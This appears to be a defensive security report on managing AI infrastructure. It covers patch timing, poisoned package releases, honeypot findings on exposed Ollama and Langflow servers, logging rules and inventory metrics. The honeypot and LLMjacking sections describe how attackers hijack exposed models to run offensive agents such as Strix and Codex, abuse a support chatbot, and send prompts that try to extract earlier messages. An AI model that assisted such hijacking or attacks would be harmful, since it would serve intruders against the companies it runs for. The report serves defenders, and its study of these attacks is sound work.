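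Five days later, attacks had succeeded against one researcher's decoys, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation. The rush to patch may have worked, or the attacks may have been slow to come anyway.

Between 11 and 17 November, outages affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on its hurry to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected. One outage with this cause shows that hasty patching can take down an important system, but it is little evidence of how often that happens, because nobody reports the emergency updates that go smoothly.

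A company can make a rough estimate for its own tools. For the invented n8n server that issues refunds, suppose an untested update has a 5% chance of stopping refunds for a day, which would cost £4,000. The expected loss is £200. Testing the update for two weeks first would avoid most of that loss, but suppose the delay leaves a 2% chance of a break-in that would cost £200,000. The expected loss from waiting is then £4,000, so the company should update immediately.

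If taking the server off the internet reduces the chance of a break-in over those two weeks from 2% to 0.1%, the expected loss from waiting falls to £200, the same as for the untested update. Three days of testing would then add only about £43 to the expected loss, and would probably catch the worst problems. These figures are guesses, but for a wide range of them, restricting access first gives the team time to test. It is also easier to undo, because someone can reopen a port in a minute, while an update that has changed the structure of a database may be hard to reverse.

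This doesn't work for a tool that has to stay public, such as a customer-service chatbot. There the team can update one copy first and send it a small share of the traffic. If the answers and error rates look normal after an hour, the team can update the rest. It should keep the previous image in case the update causes problems, but going back to that image restores the flaw, so the rollback plan should include restricting access again.

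### Automatic updates and malicious releases

Automatic updates would help most with the tools that nobody looks after. An n8n server that updated itself every night would never be four months behind, but it would also install a malicious release before anyone noticed the problem.

Two poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours 32 minutes in March 2026, by PyPI's account. A machine that installed the newest LiteLLM once a day, at a random time, had about an 11% chance of getting one of them. For a machine that updated once a week, the chance was about 1.5%. A machine that accepted only releases at least three days old would not have installed either, because PyPI had quarantined both by then.

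A waiting period works only if someone else finds the problem first. In the LiteLLM case, the malware was found quickly because a bug in it crashed a machine. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for weeks, in which case a three-day wait would not have stopped it. But waiting has almost no downside for routine releases, and some package managers can enforce it.

The wait is too long for urgent security fixes. Someone should be able to override it for a single version after confirming in the maintainers' advisory, and preferably in a second source, that it contains the fix. The company can then pin that version and its hash. This process also makes the override a named person's decision, which is useful if the release later turns out to be bad.

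Add-ons need a stricter rule. Hinton reports that in January attackers published n8n add-ons that posed as legitimate integrations, and at least eight of them stole credentials while workflows ran. Waiting three days offers little protection against an add-on that was malicious from the start and that few people have examined. It's safer to allow only add-ons that someone at the company has checked. Langflow 1.9 introduced a beta setting that lets administrators block all custom components except those on an approved list (Langflow, 2026).

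Even a genuine update can cause trouble if it installs unattended. A Langflow server that updated itself to 1.13.0 overnight would have turned off automatic login, and staff who had never set a password might have been unable to sign in the next morning. That is a nuisance on an experimental server but a serious problem on one that handles customers' refunds. It seems reasonable to let experimental tools update themselves after a few days' delay, with a nightly backup. A person should approve each update to gateways and workflow builders that other systems depend on, and the inventory should record the approver's name.

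## Monitoring AI services and keeping the inventory current

Patching can't stop an intruder who has a stolen key or knows of a flaw that nobody has reported, so the security team also has to watch how people and programs use its AI services. It needs an up-to-date inventory to know which services to watch. Much of the evidence on what to look for comes from honeypots, decoy systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, where researchers can record everything strangers do.

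### What strangers do at an open model server

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoys that imitated Ollama, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In the 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the server or list its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
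| Run a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of the prompts only tested whether a model worked. About 60% of those sent to the main text-generation endpoint asked for simple arithmetic. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) reports that the question in the title appeared repeatedly in honeypot logs, and concludes that the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

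The rarest requests were often the most dangerous. Some gave a file path instead of a model name to try to reach cloud credentials or private keys. Others tried to create models with cryptocurrency-mining code in their definitions. The decoys had no real model or file system behind them, so they can't show how often such attempts would succeed. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes an earlier campaign that abused Ollama's download feature to make servers connect to the attackers' machines.

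A high number of requests doesn't necessarily mean many attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, about 22% of everything Elzer and colleagues recorded. Many visitors aren't criminals. CyberDesserts sorted the scanners at its decoy into five classes and judged four to be mainly commercial or research operations. In 72 hours it saw no targeted attack on the AI software itself, though some visitors searched for passwords and cloud keys.

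### Two break-ins at Langflow decoys

Reiter and colleagues put real, vulnerable copies of Langflow online, which let attackers go much further than they could with an imitation. Two campaigns overlapped. One attacker wanted credentials and was active for 19 days, while the other mined cryptocurrency and was active for about 65. VulnCheck attributes each campaign to a single attacker but doesn't say how many addresses each used.

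| Event in 2026 | Credential thief | Cryptocurrency miner |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded access | 20 May | 22 April |
| Main goal reached | 30 May, credentials sent out | 29 May, mining begins |
| Audit logging turned off | not reported | 10 June |
| Last recorded event | 8 June | 25 June |

The thief first opened a command shell on the server ten days before running the program that collected the credentials. An alert about the shell would have given an owner ten days to replace the keys. The program took about 20 seconds, so an alert about the theft would have come too late to prevent it.

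The miner had access for more than five weeks before starting to mine, so an owner who watched only the processor load or the cloud bill would have missed the intrusion during that time. The miner then turned off the server's audit logging and stayed active for another 15 days, using a second flaw and starting to scan for other targets. A company needs copies of its logs on another machine and an alert when a server stops sending them.

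These campaigns show that attackers may stay for weeks if nobody stops them. VulnCheck was running the servers to study attackers, so the campaigns' length isn't evidence of how quickly a company would notice an intruder.

Searching the disk for malware may not be enough. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes a miner that deleted its installation files once it was running. Another attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, a coding assistant. A record of new processes could reveal both. Wiz, which sells this kind of monitoring, recommends watching for an AI server that starts a shell.

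### Using other people's models

LLMjacking means using someone else's model, or their account with a model provider, without permission. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, trace one operation from discovery to sale. Bots looked for exposed AI services. Machines linked to a marketplace called silver.inc then tested them, on average two to eight hours after public scanning activity. The marketplace offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%.

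The decoys behind that study recorded 35,000 attack sessions, which a companion report by Cohen and Fogel (2026) attributes to multiple attackers, not just silver.inc. By late January, a separate campaign looking for MCP servers made up 60% of the traffic.

Some people use hijacked models to attack others. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three cases from March 2026. One operator targeted a French auction site by sending a decoy Ollama server a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, an AI agent that looks for security flaws. Another sent definitions for 150 hacking tools. A third connected the coding agent Codex to a decoy LiteLLM gateway, which accepted a placeholder key.

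In this arrangement the model only decides what to do next, and the agent's tools run on the operator's own machine. The company's outgoing connections would therefore look normal while its model helped with an attack. The team would have to look at incoming requests to notice anything wrong.

Other uses are more mundane. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment in which a researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, as a powerful AI server. Visitors tried to use it to process a microprocessor's documentation and write an erotic novel. In the last week of the month-long experiment, the researcher counted 175 attempts to hijack the model.

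A public chatbot can attract similar use even if its software is secure. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a service other programs can call. They cite one that makes the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot answer coding requests. The most common targets were AI companies' own products, such as DeepSeek and Gemini, so an ordinary company's chatbot may be an unusual target. About 19% of the access routes they traced could choose or switch between accounts, so a company should watch its chatbot's total use as well as each account's.

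### What to log and when to raise an alert

These cases suggest five kinds of record for any AI service that holds credentials or costs money to run.

| Record | What it could have shown | Alert worth raising |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and key use | a gateway accepting a placeholder key | a default key works, or a key is used from an unfamiliar network |
| Configuration changes | audit logging turned off | a new administrator, scheduled task or model outside planned work |
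| New processes | a shell on a Langflow server | an AI server starts a program not on its expected list |
| Outgoing connections | credentials leaving the server | a server contacts an unfamiliar address |
| Token volume and cost | an agent running on someone else's model | one very large request, or far more tokens than usual for that hour |

AI services should send their logs to the same central security system that many companies already use to search logs and raise alerts. The monitoring software on each machine can supply process and connection records, the cloud account can supply configuration changes, and the AI gateway can supply key use and token counts. Each log entry should include the asset's inventory identifier so whoever receives an alert can look up the owner and the keys at risk. The logs should leave the machine within minutes, because a container may disappear the same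 day.

The gateway's log won't show requests from a thief who copies a provider key from the gateway and uses it directly with the provider. The team should also collect the provider's usage records and give each application its own key, so that they can trace unexpected use to one application.

Normal use is easiest to define for a server with a narrow job. The fictional n8n server that issues refunds should contact the mailbox, the order system, the payment service, the AI gateway and little else. A developer's coding assistant may run hundreds of commands and visit new sites every day, so equally strict rules would produce constant false alarms. On laptops, it makes more sense to alert on a few specific actions, such as an assistant reading a browser's saved passwords.

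Alerting on every probe would also overwhelm the team. The Ollama decoys each received an average of about 870 requests per day. If a service should require a login, refused requests from strangers are usually routine, but an accepted one needs an immediate response.

Counting tokens can reveal misuse that doesn't stand out in request counts. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, each about four characters long in English, so the Strix prompt was roughly 35,000 tokens. It instructed the agent to take at least 2,000 steps. Model servers like these keep no memory between requests, so the agent has to resend its whole context at every step, which adds up to at least 70 million tokens. If a company's chatbot normally handles 5,000 requests a day, averaging 2,000 tokens each, running the agent for a day would add 40% to the number of requests, which might look like ordinary busy traffic,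 but would multiply the number of tokens by eight.

A spending limit at the provider protects the company even if nobody sees an alert. But an attacker who uses up the limit also cuts off the company's customers, so the first alert should come well before then, perhaps at half the limit.

### Whether to store prompts

Kaspersky recommends detailed logs of requests and responses. Zenity Labs advises defenders to inspect the full request, which contains the agent's instructions, conversation and tool definitions in plain text. This text is very useful to investigators, but it can also include a customer's medical problem, an employee's complaint about a manager, or a password in code.

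Storing this text creates another copy of sensitive data that the company has to protect and may have to search or delete when someone exercises their privacy rights. Attackers also want such text, and Elzer and colleagues recorded 138 prompts that tried to make the model reveal earlier messages.

A sensible default is to keep the details of each request for a year, including the time, caller, key identifier, model, token count and names of any tools, but not the text. These details would have been enough to flag all three of Zenity Labs' cases, because one request was enormous, another listed 150 tools and the third used a placeholder key.

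They would not be enough to work out which customer records an intruder had read. For services that handle such records, the company could keep the text for two weeks or so in a separate store, open only to a few investigators, and log every time someone reads it. If an agent can take actions, the team should also keep a record of each action for longer. An entry such as "Refunded £40 on order 1182" is more useful in an investigation, and less intrusive, than the conversation that led to it.

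### The US government's logging rules

In May 2026 the White House budget office replaced its 2021 logging rules for federal agencies with memorandum M-26-14. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, explains that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved impractical and too expensive for most agencies. The new rules list eleven activities that the logs must support, such as finding out who performed an operation and how much data an incident affected. Logs must remain immediately searchable by security staff for six months and retrievable for a year.

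The memorandum discusses AI as a tool for analysing logs but does not specifically address logging AI services. Its requirements still apply to a model server or gateway that is part of an agency's information system, including one a contractor runs for the agency.

It also sets four maturity levels, with minimum shares of assets that must be in the inventory and have usable logs. The logging share covers only assets already in the inventory, so multiplying the two shares gives the minimum share of all assets that must have usable logs.

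| Level | Assets in the inventory | Inventoried assets with logs | All assets with logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

An agency at level 3 could therefore lack logs for 19% of its assets, and unapproved AI tools are especially likely to be among them. If 40 of a system's 1,000 assets were AI tools, an agency could reach the top inventory level without recording any of those tools.

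Level 3 also requires only three months of searchable logs, although the memorandum's baseline requires six. Agencies should follow the stricter rule. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that CISA published the supporting guidance on 20 August. That makes level 1 due on 18 December 2026 and level 3 on 6 July 2027. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* adds that CISA also encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use the guidance, which includes free self-assessment tools.

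### How often to scan

Suppose a new exposure appears at a random time and an attacker reaches it T hours later. If the company scans every I hours, the wait until the next scan is equally likely to be anything from zero to I. The chance that the scan comes first is therefore T/I, or 100% if T is longer than I.

| Time until the attacker arrives | Weekly scan | Daily scan | Scan every six hours |
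|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 20 hours | 12% | 83% | 100% |
| 186 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three times come from different kinds of event, and none is a reliable average for newly exposed servers. In the experiment Kaspersky describes, Shodan found the decoy within three hours and strangers began checking its capabilities about an hour later, but that was only reconnaissance. Twenty hours is the time between a Langflow advisory and the first attack on decoys that were already online. The 186 hours run from the launch of one of VulnCheck's Langflow decoys to the first shell on it.

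The formula also assumes that attacks always come after the same delay. If attackers are equally likely to arrive in any hour, with an average wait of 20 hours, some will arrive very early. The chance that the scan comes first is then

(20/I) × (1 − e<sup>−I/20</sup>),

where e is about 2.718. A weekly scan still has a 12% chance, but a daily scan's chance falls from 83% to 58%.

Two further assumptions are that the scan never misses a service and that someone closes the exposure immediately. If closing it takes eight hours, daily scanning prevents an attack that comes 20 hours after the service is exposed only (20 − 8)/24 = 50% of the time. Responding faster could then help as much as scanning more often.

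People mostly set up new servers during working hours, so the timing of a daily scan matters. Suppose servers appear evenly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and attackers find each one 20 hours later. A daily scan at 8 a.m. would find only 62.5% of the servers before attackers do, because it would be too late for those that appeared before noon. Moving the scan to 6 p.m. would find all of them first, without any extra scans.

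### Updating the inventory when something changes

The company can often learn of a new asset without waiting for a scan. A small program can watch the cloud provider's audit log for new machines and open ports and turn each entry into a draft inventory record. It can also list the person who made the change as temporary owner and start an external check of the address. If an automated deployment account made the change, the program can list the team responsible for the code instead.

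A purchase order, a contract renewal or an announcement of a new subprocessor can prompt questions about a vendor's AI. Each new OAuth grant, service account or API key in the identity system should either match an existing inventory record or lead to a new one.

Before an employee leaves, the team needs a list of the assets they own, the keys they created and the agents that act through their account. Someone else should take over each asset before the employee's last day. Closing the account isn't enough, because some keys keep working afterwards. It can also stop a production server that relies on the employee's personal token. The team should run the same check when an employee moves to another department, since they keep an account but may no longer look after their assets.

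Regular scans and searches of company records are still necessary for assets that leave no such trace, but they should turn up fewer surprises.

### Retiring an asset and its keys

An unused AI tool can remain dangerous as long as its keys work, as was the case with Klue's forgotten prototype credential. Retiring a tool should therefore be a planned job with an owner and a completion date.

The owner first checks the logs for recent use. A month without requests is good evidence that nobody needs a chatbot, but a workflow that prepares annual accounts may run only once a year. If in doubt, the team can block access for two weeks and leave the machine intact. Anyone who still depends on it will probably complain, and the team can quickly restore access.

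Next, the team exports whatever the company has to keep and cancels every credential at the service that issued it, including OAuth grants and the keys other programs use to call the retired tool. The team should then watch for attempts to use the cancelled keys. A failed request from a company server probably means somebody forgot to update a program, while one from an unknown address may mean somebody stole the key.

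Deleting the machine still leaves behind container images and backups, which may hold passwords, and any vector database, which may hold copies of contracts. If a domain name still points to the old cloud address, the provider may give that address to another customer, who could then run a website under the company's name. If a vendor ran the tool, the company should ask for written confirmation that the vendor has deleted its data.

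When an asset is retired, the company should keep its record in the inventory, marked as retired, for at least as long as it keeps the asset's logs, in case a release the asset once ran turns out to have been malicious.

### Measuring whether the inventory is current

A few measures can show whether all this is working, but each of them is easy to game.

| Measure | Formula | How to game it | How to check |
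|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | assets with an active owner who has confirmed the record ÷ all discovered assets | name one manager as owner of everything | ask a random sample of owners what their assets do |
| Time to record | median of (time recorded − time the asset appeared) | count from when the team discovered the asset | compare with the creation time in the cloud log |
| Log coverage | assets whose logs arrived in the past day ÷ all discovered assets | send logs with nothing useful in them | trigger a harmless test event and look for it |
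| Surprises | new assets first found by a scan or search ÷ all new assets | scan less often | publish the number of scans beside the result |
| Leftover keys | working keys from retired assets ÷ all keys those assets held | leave keys out of the records | compare with each provider's own list of active keys |

A more thorough search can lower the share of known assets that have an owner. Suppose 80 of 100 known assets have one. If the team then finds 50 forgotten assets, none with an owner, the share falls from 80% to 53%. The company is safer because it now knows about those 50 assets, but a manager who looks only at the percentage would think the team was doing worse.

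The time to record has a similar problem. Suppose ten servers appear in January. The team records six after one day and finds the other four 200 days later. Until then, both the median and the average are one day, because the calculation leaves out servers nobody knows about. After the discovery, the median is still one day but the average is about 81. It is more informative to publish the share recorded within a day, which is now 60%, and to revise January's result whenever another server from that month turns up.

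If managers reward the team for high percentages, they give it a reason to stop looking. They can avoid this by separately reporting the number of long-forgotten assets the team has found, and judging the team on how quickly each one gets an owner or is shut down.
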